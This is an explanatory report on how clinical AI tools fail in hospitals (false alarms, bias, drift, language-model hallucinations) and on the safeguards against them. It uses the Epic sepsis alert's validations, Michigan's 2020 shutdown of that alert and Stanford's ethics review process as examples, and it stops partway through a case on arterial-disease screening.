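# Ethics review, patient consent and fallback procedures for unreliable clinical AI

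## How AI advice fails in hospitals and what the safeguards are

A clinical AI tool is software that uses a statistical or machine-learning model to produce an alert, score, finding or recommendation for patient care. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, mostly formulas that estimate a patient's risk. They now have many more tools, and some of the newer ones generate text.

Some AI advice is wrong, and hospitals have three main ways to keep it from harming patients. A regulator or committee can examine a tool before staff use it. Staff can tell patients about the tool, or ask their permission, at the time of care. When the advice is wrong or the software fails, clinicians can reject the advice, switch the tool off and carry on without it.

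### The tools a patient may meet

The most common kind of AI advice in hospitals is the risk score. Software takes vital signs, laboratory results and medical history from the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital's main database on its patients, and calculates the chance that a patient will, for example, deteriorate overnight or return within a month of going home. If the score passes a threshold, a nurse or doctor gets an alert. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey of American hospitals for the federal office that oversees health IT. Among hospitals with predictive AI, about nine in ten used it to forecast risks for inpatients, while fewer than half used it to recommend treatments.

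AI image readers check mammograms, lung scans, retinal photographs and tissue slides for signs of disease. Most support a specialist by marking a suspicious spot or moving an urgent scan up the queue. A few are autonomous AI, meaning staff use the result at the point of care without a specialist reviewing it first. In *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, Patil, Jha and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 publications and judged the evidence for diagnostic AI most consistent in imaging, though many of the studies relied on past records or on a single hospital.

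The newest clinical AI tools are language models, which generate text. Doctors use them to summarise long records, draft notes or list possible diagnoses.

### False alarms and missed cases

A risk score or an image reader can flag a patient who is fine or fail to flag one who is ill. Patil and colleagues list the usual consequences: false alarms in diagnosis lead to needless scans, biopsies, referrals and anxiety, while missing a stroke or tumour delays treatment. A hospital can reduce one kind of error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other.

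Suppose a tool monitors 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will deteriorate. It flags 40 of those 50, and also 95 of the 950 who will stay well. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the tool does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. But a nurse answering an alert wants to know the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition, which here is only 40 of 135, or about 30%. On a ward where only 10 patients in 1,000 will deteriorate, the tool with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 8 of the 10 along with 99 patients who will stay well, and the PPV falls to about 7%.

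Studies often report a different number, the AUROC, which measures how well a tool ranks patients. It is the chance that the tool scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUROC does not depend on where the hospital sets the threshold, so nobody can work out from it alone how many alerts a nurse will get in a shift or how many will be false.

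Staff adapt to the alerts they get. Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after many false ones, so when a tool has a low positive predictive value (PPV), staff can miss patients it correctly flagged. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It becomes more dangerous as a tool improves, because errors become so rare that staff stop looking for them.

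### Failures that an average hides

A tool can perform well overall and still do badly for some patients. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University, describes how this happens with risk scores. If developers train a model on records that reflect past inequalities in care, the model may underestimate risk in non-white patients. Those patients then trigger fewer alerts, and doctors step up their care later. The paper argues that hospitals should treat this as a safety problem, as they would any other cause of delayed treatment. The same can happen between rural and urban patients, or between patients with different types of insurance.

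A tool's performance also changes over time as patients, practice or data change, even if nothing in the software breaks. This is called drift. It can happen when a hospital starts admitting sicker people, doctors order a test earlier than they used to, or a laboratory changes its equipment. Moving a tool to a new hospital can worsen its performance similarly, but all at once, as outside tests of the Epic sepsis alert showed.

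Clinical AI tools can also stop running. Users notice when a summarising tool goes down, because the summary is missing. An outage in an alert system is harder to notice, because nurses also see no alerts when the system is working and nothing has triggered one.

### Invented content: the Mount Sinai preprint

Language models can hallucinate, meaning they write fluent statements about a patient that have no basis in the record. Older tools did not fail this way. Staff discover a false alarm when they go to the bedside, but an invented detail in a summary is harder to notice because it looks like every other line.

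In a September 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai, a New York health system, Bodanki and colleagues tested an AI summariser for hallucinations across seven hospitals. The tool is in everyday use and is built into the EHR software of Epic, a large American vendor. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports that the team collected 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters. To avoid checking them all by hand, they built an AI detector that split each summary into single factual claims and checked each claim for hallucinations. They developed the detector on 30 summaries and compared it with physicians' judgments on another 5, where the two agreed on 96.95% of 295 claims. In the remaining 671 summaries, the detector flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims.

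That works out at about seven flagged claims in an average summary of sixty. The detector and the physicians disagreed on about 3% of claims, so the true rate could be roughly 9% to 15% if every disagreement ran in the same direction, and five summaries is a small sample even for that range. The definition of a hallucination affects the rate more. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Chiranthan, 2026) scored AI-written clinical notes under two definitions. The hallucination rate was 35% when anything absent from the visit transcript counted as invented, and 9% when the scoring allowed ordinary medical inference, such as replacing a patient's words with the clinical term.

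Other published rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025), a study from the London company Tortus AI, reported a rate of 1.47% for AI-written notes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reported that 42% of summaries by GPT-4, a model from 2023, contained at least one hallucination. By that measure, the rate for the Mount Sinai summaries would probably be close to 100%. The emergency study also graded harm, which an error rate alone leaves out. The average error scored 0.57 on a scale of 0 to 7, and only three errors were rated as possibly causing permanent harm.

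Two other results from Mount Sinai may matter more than the 11.79%. First, the tool drew on an average of only 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes often repeat each other, so skipping one does not always lose information, but it is hard to believe that 94% of them were redundant. Second, when the researchers had the tool write the same summary again, the two versions had the same meaning in only 37.9% of 385 pairs. Two doctors who request a summary of the same patient may well get summaries that differ in meaning, and a committee that approves the tool after reviewing a sample of its output has not seen the summary that the next doctor will get.

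The researchers also surveyed clinicians. Almost all (97.8%) found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as a sign of distrust, but it could as easily suggest that too many clinicians trust the tool, given that the detector flagged nearly one claim in eight.

### Review before use

A regulator, an ethics board and a hospital committee might each review an AI tool before it affects a patient's care. Many tools reach patients after passing only the hospital committee's review, or without passing any.

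In the United States, companies must submit AI-enabled medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for testing of safety and efficacy before sale, according to the American Hospital Association, a trade association. This requirement covers most AI tools that read medical images. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians if it meets certain conditions, including that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Joyce and colleagues add that many administrative and documentation tools fall outside the FDA's authority, and some fall outside any federal regulation. Several agencies share the remaining oversight, and a growing number of state laws also apply.

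An institutional review board (IRB), which many countries call a research ethics committee, must approve research on people before it begins. Its members weigh the risks to participants against the likely benefits and decide whether researchers must obtain informed consent, which is permission a patient gives after being told what would matter to the decision. An IRB's authority depends on whether a project counts as research, which American rules define roughly as a systematic investigation meant to produce knowledge that applies beyond the case at hand. A hospital goes to its IRB to run a trial of an alert, but usually does not if it switches on the same alert to improve its own care. This distinction is disputed.

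A new drug goes through trials in volunteers, overseen by an institutional review board, and then through FDA review, whereas a new risk score may arrive with the hospital's electronic health record (EHR) system. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from their EHR vendor.

Much of the work therefore falls to the hospital's AI governance committee, which decides whether an AI tool may be used in care and under what conditions. Joyce and colleagues recommend that the committee assess each proposed tool by the likelihood and severity of harmful errors. It should also name the people responsible for the tool, keep a searchable inventory of every tool in use, and decide in advance who can pause one in an emergency. The committee can monitor a tool for as long as the hospital uses it, which an IRB cannot do, but unlike either outside body, it belongs to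 the organisation that wants the tool. Its best check is local validation, which means testing a tool on the hospital's own patients before relying on it. One way to do this is silent evaluation, in which the hospital runs the tool on live patient data but hides the output from staff so that it doesn't affect care.

### How many hospitals use these tools, and how many test them

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their electronic health record (EHR), up from 66% a year earlier, according to Chang and colleagues. The figure was 86% among hospitals that belong to a larger system and 37% among independent ones. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, was less common. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reported from the same 2024 survey that 31.5% of hospitals had it in their EHR and another 24.7% planned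 to add it within a year. These numbers are two years old, and today's are surely higher. Among doctors, 81% now use AI in their work, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in Garewal (2026), *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*.

Chang and colleagues also asked hospitals with predictive AI whether they evaluated it.

| Share of hospitals with predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
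|---|---|---|
| Tested at least some models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least some models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least some models after introduction | not asked | 79% |
| Monitored all or most models after introduction | not asked | 58% |

The trend is good. The "all or most" rows matter most, because testing one model does not protect a patient whose care relies on another. About three hospitals in ten could not report testing most of their models for accuracy, and four in ten could not report monitoring most of them. The hospitals reported these figures themselves, and only about half of those invited replied. Their answers do not show how demanding the tests were or what happened to models that did badly. Although the survey went to the person at each hospital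 who knew most about its health IT, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested any models for accuracy.

Two-thirds of these hospitals had a committee or task force for predictive AI, and three-quarters held more than one group accountable for evaluation. Having several groups could add layers of checking, but each group could also assume another has done it, and Joyce and colleagues report that clear accountability for individual tools is often lacking. Smaller, rural and independent hospitals were less likely to test the tools on their own patients, even though developers at large academic centres are unlikely to have had those patients in mind.

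### During care, and when the advice is wrong

Even careful review misses some errors, and patients may catch some of these during care. AHRQ, the federal agency for research on healthcare quality, observes that patients often do not know AI is involved in their care, and argues that those who can review AI-assisted content may catch mistakes in it. Patients know which leg hurts and which drugs they take, but they cannot tell whether a risk score has drifted. Notification means telling patients that AI is used, without asking their permission. Informed consent also lets them refuse. Consent does not improve a bad tool, however, and the right to refuse depends on the hospital having another way to provide the care.

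An override is a clinician's decision not to follow a tool's output. It is the most flexible safeguard, because it can deal with errors nobody foresaw, but probably also the most fragile, because the clinician has to notice the error, have time to check it and be free to act on the answer. At NYU Langone Health in New York, doctors in training edited AI-written summaries less than human-written ones, although senior doctors found more mistakes in the AI-written ones, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The way a hospital introduces a tool can make overriding easier. When Stanford University (2026) tested AI-written discharge summaries on a 24-bed unit, the unit's 11 doctors received drafts by email each morning and could ignore them.

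Fallback is how care continues when a tool is wrong, paused or unavailable. It was trivial for the Stanford doctors, because they still knew how to write a summary and had the record in front of them. It is harder where a hospital has reorganised work around a tool, for instance by cutting the rounds on which nurses checked for patients getting worse. Such a hospital needs a written procedure, enough staff to carry it out, and people who have practised it recently. It also needs someone with the authority to turn the tool off, and a way to tell when it has stopped.

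## The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe immune response to infection that can damage a patient's organs. Each year 1.7 million American adults develop it and about 270,000 die, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But early sepsis is easy to confuse with other illnesses, because many hospital patients have fever, a fast heartbeat or low blood pressure without having sepsis.

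In 2018 Epic, the electronic health record vendor, released software designed to predict sepsis before it becomes obvious. Hundreds of American hospitals switched it on, and Dutta and colleagues think it may be the most widely used machine-learning model in health care.

### How the first version worked

Epic developed the first version on 405,000 patient encounters (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). The records came from three health organisations. The model used penalised logistic regression. The software multiplies each item from the record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. "Penalised" means that the fitting procedure kept the weights small, so that chance patterns in the training records had less influence. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 to 20 minutes.

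Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing clinical AI at the University of Michigan's hospital, explained the score as the percentage chance that a patient would develop sepsis in the next six hours (University of Michigan, *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*). Each hospital chose the threshold for an alert. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that Epic suggested a value between 5 and 8, and that Michigan's hospital operations committee chose 6. If the score was a percentage, a patient who had just reached Michigan's threshold had a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time, so false alarms were part of the design.

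The model's inputs included whether the patient was getting antibiotics. This later caused problems, because a doctor who orders antibiotics usually already suspects an infection.

### The 2021 Michigan validation

Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before anyone had independently evaluated it, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) drew attention to the problem by comparing the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%). The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%).

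The model therefore caught 843 cases, and about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. These figures overstate the benefit, because doctors had given most of the 843 patients timely antibiotics anyway. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

MedCity News (2021) reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. This misreads the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk. At a threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of hospitalisations correctly. Software that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly, because most patients do not have sepsis.

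Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich. It argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would suit attending doctors and nurses. Each health system, it said, had to find its own balance. Epic added that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified the 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

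The point about the 183 patients is fair, since earlier treatment might have saved some of them. The argument about thresholds is weaker. The threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and a higher one would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases than the 67% already missed. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUROC, which is where Michigan's result differed most clearly from Epic's.

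Part of that difference came from how sepsis was defined. A researcher quoted in Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but objected that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis during a stay without showing when it began, so it may not reveal whether an alert came early enough to be useful.

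### Predictions made after the doctor had acted

Kamran and colleagues examined the timing problem using 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. They calculated the first version's performance three times, each time discarding more of the later scores. The strictest calculation used only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that helps to detect sepsis).

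| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that a doctor suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the formal criteria. Much of the model's apparent accuracy therefore came from information that existed only because a doctor was already worried. Early scores are also based on less data, which could account for some of the fall, but that explanation doesn't make the early alerts more useful to nurses.

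### Results at other hospitals

The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) found that the first version had a sensitivity of 14.7% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments. In a separate network of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several conditions, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

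*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside tests of Epic's tools. The first sepsis model had a pooled AUROC of 0.65, from 11 sites and 922,754 patients. Two of the three studies used overlapping Michigan admissions, so there is slightly less evidence for this figure than there seems to be. Epic's tool for predicting the risk of death within a year scored 0.76, against 0.89 in Epic's own tests, and its tool for predicting missed appointments scored 0.62 against 0.77. Epic's figure was closer for the Deterioration Index, which warns that a patient on a ward may need intensive care or die. It scored 0.79 against Epic's 0.80.

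In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson said that most of the pooled studies tested first-generation models and that Epic advises customers to validate tools locally. Both statements are consistent with the evidence. The results varied so much between sites that Patel and colleagues warn against using their averages to predict how a tool will perform at a particular hospital.

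All these studies measure how well the scores match diagnoses. They cannot show whether the alert reduces deaths at a hospital, because that also depends on how staff respond. Staff might ignore an accurate alert, or an inaccurate one might prompt them to look again at a few patients in time to help.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

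*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. It covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had retrained the model before switching it on. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

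| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who developed sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

This is an improvement over the first version, which the researchers kept running silently on the same patients and which had a PPV of only 7% to 14% at 60% sensitivity. The new version also did nearly as well when the researchers counted only the scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, so it depends far less on doctors' orders than the first version did.

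The most practical finding is that the hospitals needed different thresholds. Michigan would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14. Even with retrained models, the same score meant different things at different hospitals, so a hospital can find the right threshold only by validating the model locally.

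The table also shows why no single number is enough. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, but its PPV was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common there. A high AUROC may also reflect easy comparisons. When Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, the AUROC was 0.89 across 198,494 encounters. But 68% of those patients went home from the emergency department, and most of them were probably easy to distinguish from patients with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

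The four-system study's results also call for caution because it counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. Patients with untreated sepsis were therefore counted as not having it. The alert was also live during the study. If it prompted doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, some patients may have met the definition because of the alert, and the study would have counted those alerts as correct predictions. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that this effect was small.

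Many hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version of the alert. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025 the second version was in use at 95 organisations with 731 hospitals, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. That was four years after the Michigan validation and almost three years after the second version came out. Some of the organisations using the first version have surely switched since.

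### What the alert does for 1,000 patients

In Michigan's figures for the second version, about 41 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. At the threshold of 14, the alert catches about 25 of them and misses 16. It also flags about 163 of the 959 patients who do not develop sepsis. Staff therefore get alerts for about 188 patients, of whom 25 develop sepsis, which gives the PPV of 13%.

The 41 patients with sepsis don't include those who met the definition in their first hour without a blood count. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from that hour unless a blood count is available, because early scores are erratic. At Michigan, the researchers excluded these patients, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases. Including them adds roughly 18 patients for whom the model had no usable score, so the alert catches about 25 of 59. Doctors were probably already treating many of the 18, since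 the definition involves cultures and antibiotics, but a hospital that expects its alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases should know that it catches closer to 40%.

Whether 163 false alarms are too many depends on what staff do about each one. If a nurse spends five minutes at the bedside, the false alarms take about 14 hours of nursing time per 1,000 patients, which seems a reasonable use of time for 25 early warnings. If every alert leads to blood tests and antibiotics, 163 patients get them unnecessarily. These figures hold only if each patient triggers at most one alert.

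### Counting stays and counting scores

The model scores a patient every 15 minutes, and the median patient at Michigan had 93 scores. A researcher who checks whether the model ever flagged a patient during a stay gets a very different result from one who checks each score separately.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, evaluated the second version of Epic's model per patient and per prediction on the same data. They used 31,951 hospitalisations at three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where the model was running in silent mode. They set the threshold at 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

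The analysis by stay used one score per hospitalisation, which was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis began or, if the patient did not have sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every true one.

The researchers also evaluated the scores at each hour of a hospital stay, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and checking whether sepsis began in the next eight. By this method, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or about 24 false alarms for every true one.

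Suppose a patient's score passes the threshold on Monday, falls, and passes it again on Thursday morning, a few hours before sepsis begins. Counting by stay treats this as a success and ignores Monday's alert, while counting by score treats that alert as a false alarm, which it was for the nurse who answered it. Short stays also limit false alarms. The median stay at Tufts was 6.8 days for patients with sepsis but 4.7 hours for those without it, so most patients without sepsis went home before the model had many chances to flag them wrongly.

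The by-score AUROC at Tufts was also lower than in the four-system study, where it was 0.81 to 0.85 at three of the systems and 0.75 at Michigan when the researchers looked 12 hours ahead. Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients. Its researchers also calculated performance separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which probably made the test harder. Most sepsis began early, so a model can get a higher AUROC in a pooled calculation just by giving new arrivals higher scores.

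The better way to count depends on how the hospital uses the alert. Counting by stay is reasonable if an alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, because one early flag is then enough. If each alert sends a nurse to the bedside, counting by score better reflects the nurse's workload. In the four-system study, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. A hospital that reads only the headline AUROC could plan for a workload several times too small.

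Most hospitals do not let the software repeat an alert every 15 minutes. Alert silencing suppresses further alerts about a patient for a set time after the first. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, an eight-hour silence substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the PPV stayed low. Silencing may limit alert fatigue, but it cannot make the remaining alerts more accurate.

Silencing the software after an alert can also do harm. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence, the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm first, which silences the software during the hours when a second alert would have been right. A hospital could avoid some of this by letting a sharp rise in the score trigger a new alert during the silence, or by having a nurse or a team meeting check the flagged patients instead of relying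 on a timer.

### Michigan switches the alert off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first patient with COVID-19, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off the sepsis alert. Nurses had reported far more alerts than they could manage. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to a medical journal, describes the case. One of its authors chaired the hospital's AI governance committee, which decided to switch off the alert.

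The letter presents the Epic sepsis alert as an extreme case of drift. Epic had trained the model before the pandemic, when a fever in a hospital patient was often a sign of bacterial infection. In spring 2020, hospitals filled with patients whose fevers were caused by a virus. The software had not changed and its temperature data were correct, but fever was no longer as reliable a sign of bacterial infection as it had been in the training records.

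Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later measured the surge in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. They studied four health systems, including Michigan, and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Between the third week before the first COVID-19 case and the third week after it, the number of patients in hospital fell by 35% because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

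Part of that rise came from sending surgery patients home, not from drift. Surgery patients tend to be healthier, so without them a larger share of the remaining patients triggers alerts. Even if the missing patients had never triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share only to about 14%. The rest of the rise must have come from the remaining patients, who were sicker, had COVID-19, or both.

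It is less clear whether the alerts had become less accurate. The 24-hospital study did not measure accuracy, and one would expect a working model to produce more alerts on a ward full of very sick people. The letter calls the alerts spurious but gives no figures. The committee probably had good reason to act either way. Staff were overwhelmed, and the usual response to a sepsis alert was designed for bacterial infections, so even a correct warning might have led to the wrong treatment.

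Neither publication describes a replacement for the alert. They also do not report whether staff recognised sepsis later or more patients died during the pause. Without a replacement, doctors and nurses presumably watched for sepsis as they had before, by checking vital signs and observing patients at the bedside. This fallback can work if staff still have the habit and the time, but time was short in April 2020. The shutdown was temporary. By November 2021 Singh described the threshold of 6 as current practice at Michigan, and the first version continued to trigger live alerts there until the second replaced it in 2024.

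Michigan found the problem when nurses complained and a committee with the authority to act listened. This worked because the drift made the alert fire more often. If the change had lowered patients' scores instead, the alert would have fired less often, and nurses would have had nothing to complain about while patients with sepsis went unflagged. Software updates can cause failures of that kind, for instance by changing how the EHR defines a variable the model uses. Finlayson and colleagues therefore recommend automated monitoring alongside an easy way for staff to report concerns. Even a weekly count of patients with alerts would have helped in 2020. Across the 24 hospitals, the share of patients with alerts had been steady at 9% or 10% for two months, then reached 11% in the second week of the pandemic and 15% in the third.

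### Who reviewed the alert

The IRB at each of the four systems approved the 2026 validation of the alert and waived informed consent because studying existing records posed minimal risk. Boards did not always classify such research the same way. For the 24-hospital study, three boards gave approval, while New York University's considered the project outside its regulations. The Tufts board exempted a separate study by Tufts researchers from review.

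These decisions covered the researchers' use of the records, not the live alert. The alert carried more risk than a statistical analysis of old scores because it could send a nurse to a patient's bedside or prompt a doctor to start antibiotics. None of the studies mentions an ethics review of the alert itself. Hospital committees made the decisions about it that the studies describe. At Michigan, the operations committee set the threshold, and the AI governance committee later switched the alert off. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without testing them internally.

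Individual clinicians could not easily make up for that because, as *Augmentation or erosion* points out, they see one patient at a time. A single false alarm looks much the same whether the PPV is 12% or 40%, and a missed case is even harder to notice because there was no alert. Finding out that an alert misses two cases in three requires a count across thousands of patients.

Silent evaluation provides that count before anyone relies on the tool. Although it would not have predicted the pandemic, a few months of silent evaluation at Michigan would have shown that the first version alerted on 18% of patients, missed sepsis cases, and rarely flagged anyone doctors were not already treating.

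Mass General Brigham ran the second version silently for almost six months in 2024 before deciding whether to use it in care. Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 9 would catch 82% of sepsis cases and that about one in nine flagged patients would have sepsis. The results depended on how sepsis was defined. Under the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals' sepsis care, the AUROC was higher (0.94 instead of 0.89), but the PPV at a comparable threshold was lower, at about 7%. Before turning on the alerts, a hospital can use these numbers to decide how many false alarms it will accept and who should answer them.

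Silent testing is harder once an alert is in use. Wong and colleagues write that the ideal test would have run both versions silently side by side, but that this was not feasible because the four health systems depended on the alerts for patient care. Michigan, one of the four, had switched its alert off in the first weeks of the pandemic.

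## Ethics review at Stanford Health Care

Stanford Health Care, a multi-hospital system in California, reviews the ethics of every AI tool proposed for use there, whether or not the project counts as research. None of the sepsis studies describes such a safeguard. The ethics review is part of the "fair, useful and reliable model" (FURM) assessment, which also covers a tool's likely benefits, finances and technical needs.

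### From intake to decision

*Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-stage assessment. In the first stage, staff define the problem the tool would solve, simulate how much good it could do with the staff available, project its finances and examine its ethics. In the second, they work out how to connect the tool to the hospital's software and who will be responsible for it. In the third, they plan how to test the tool in practice and monitor it afterwards.

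A Stanford lab called HEAL-AI does the ethics review. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, a small team has 30 days to finish it, and the members need not be machine learning experts. They begin with an intake interview to learn how the tool works and where it would fit into care. They then interview 8 to 10 people from three groups: people developing the tool or planning its introduction, clinicians who would use it, and current or former Stanford patients. The questions cover topics such as privacy, consent, cost, bias and the burden on staff.

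The lab also holds focus groups with its Patient Partner Panel, a standing group of patients it trains in the basics of AI. The panel and a group of AI ethics experts review the draft report. The final version goes to the proposers and to the Data Science Executive Committee, whose members lead the hospital system and the medical school. The committee decides whether the tool goes ahead.

Eight to ten interviews across three groups means about three people per group, which is enough to discover a concern but not to learn how many nurses or patients share it. The patients are volunteers, and a panel trained in AI knows more about it than most people who will encounter the tool. HEAL-AI describes the number of interviews as a balance between hearing a range of views and finishing quickly, which seems fair as long as nobody treats the interviews as a survey.

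### The search for conflicting values

The team uses the interviews mainly to find what Callahan and colleagues call "value collisions", where the people affected by a tool want different things from it. The team sorts the transcripts by theme and compares what each group said. Where the groups' values or expectations differ, the team uses its report to recommend a change to the tool, to how staff will use it or to the plan for monitoring it.

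The second version of the Epic sepsis alert shows why this might be useful. At Michigan, it raised about 163 false alarms for every 25 cases it caught. A developer might want a lower threshold to catch more cases, while a nurse with eight patients might want a higher one. A patient might accept an extra blood test but not an unnecessary course of antibiotics. More accurate statistics would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about which error is worse. HEAL-AI puts that question to its patient panel, whereas at Michigan a hospital committee decided it.

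In 2024 the interviews followed seven principles: responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoiding harm, and patients' autonomy. Each came with practical questions, such as who answers for the tool's performance once it is running, whether staff can switch it off, and what patients should be told. (HEAL-AI's directors have since published a proposal on that last question.)

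Looking for conflict among developers, doctors and patients can reveal problems that the writers of a checklist didn't foresee. But it can miss an error that everyone shares. If all three groups like a tool that doesn't work, interviews wouldn't reveal this, so the method depends on somebody else having tested the tool properly.

### One report, from concern to recommendation

HEAL-AI's *Resources* offers three ethics reports for download, on a tool that helps radiologists write reports, a scribe that drafts notes on clinic visits, and a tool that predicts whether appealing an insurer's refusal to pay will succeed and drafts the appeal letter. An older case is useful here because Callahan and colleagues published the ethics findings with the hospital's financial analysis and its recommendations, after removing confidential figures.

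The tool screened for peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that can lead to amputation if doctors find it late. It would estimate the risk for patients aged 50 or over who had no diagnosis. If the risk was above a threshold, it would alert the patient's primary care doctor, who would order a test comparing blood pressure in the ankle and the arm and refer the patient to a specialist if necessary.

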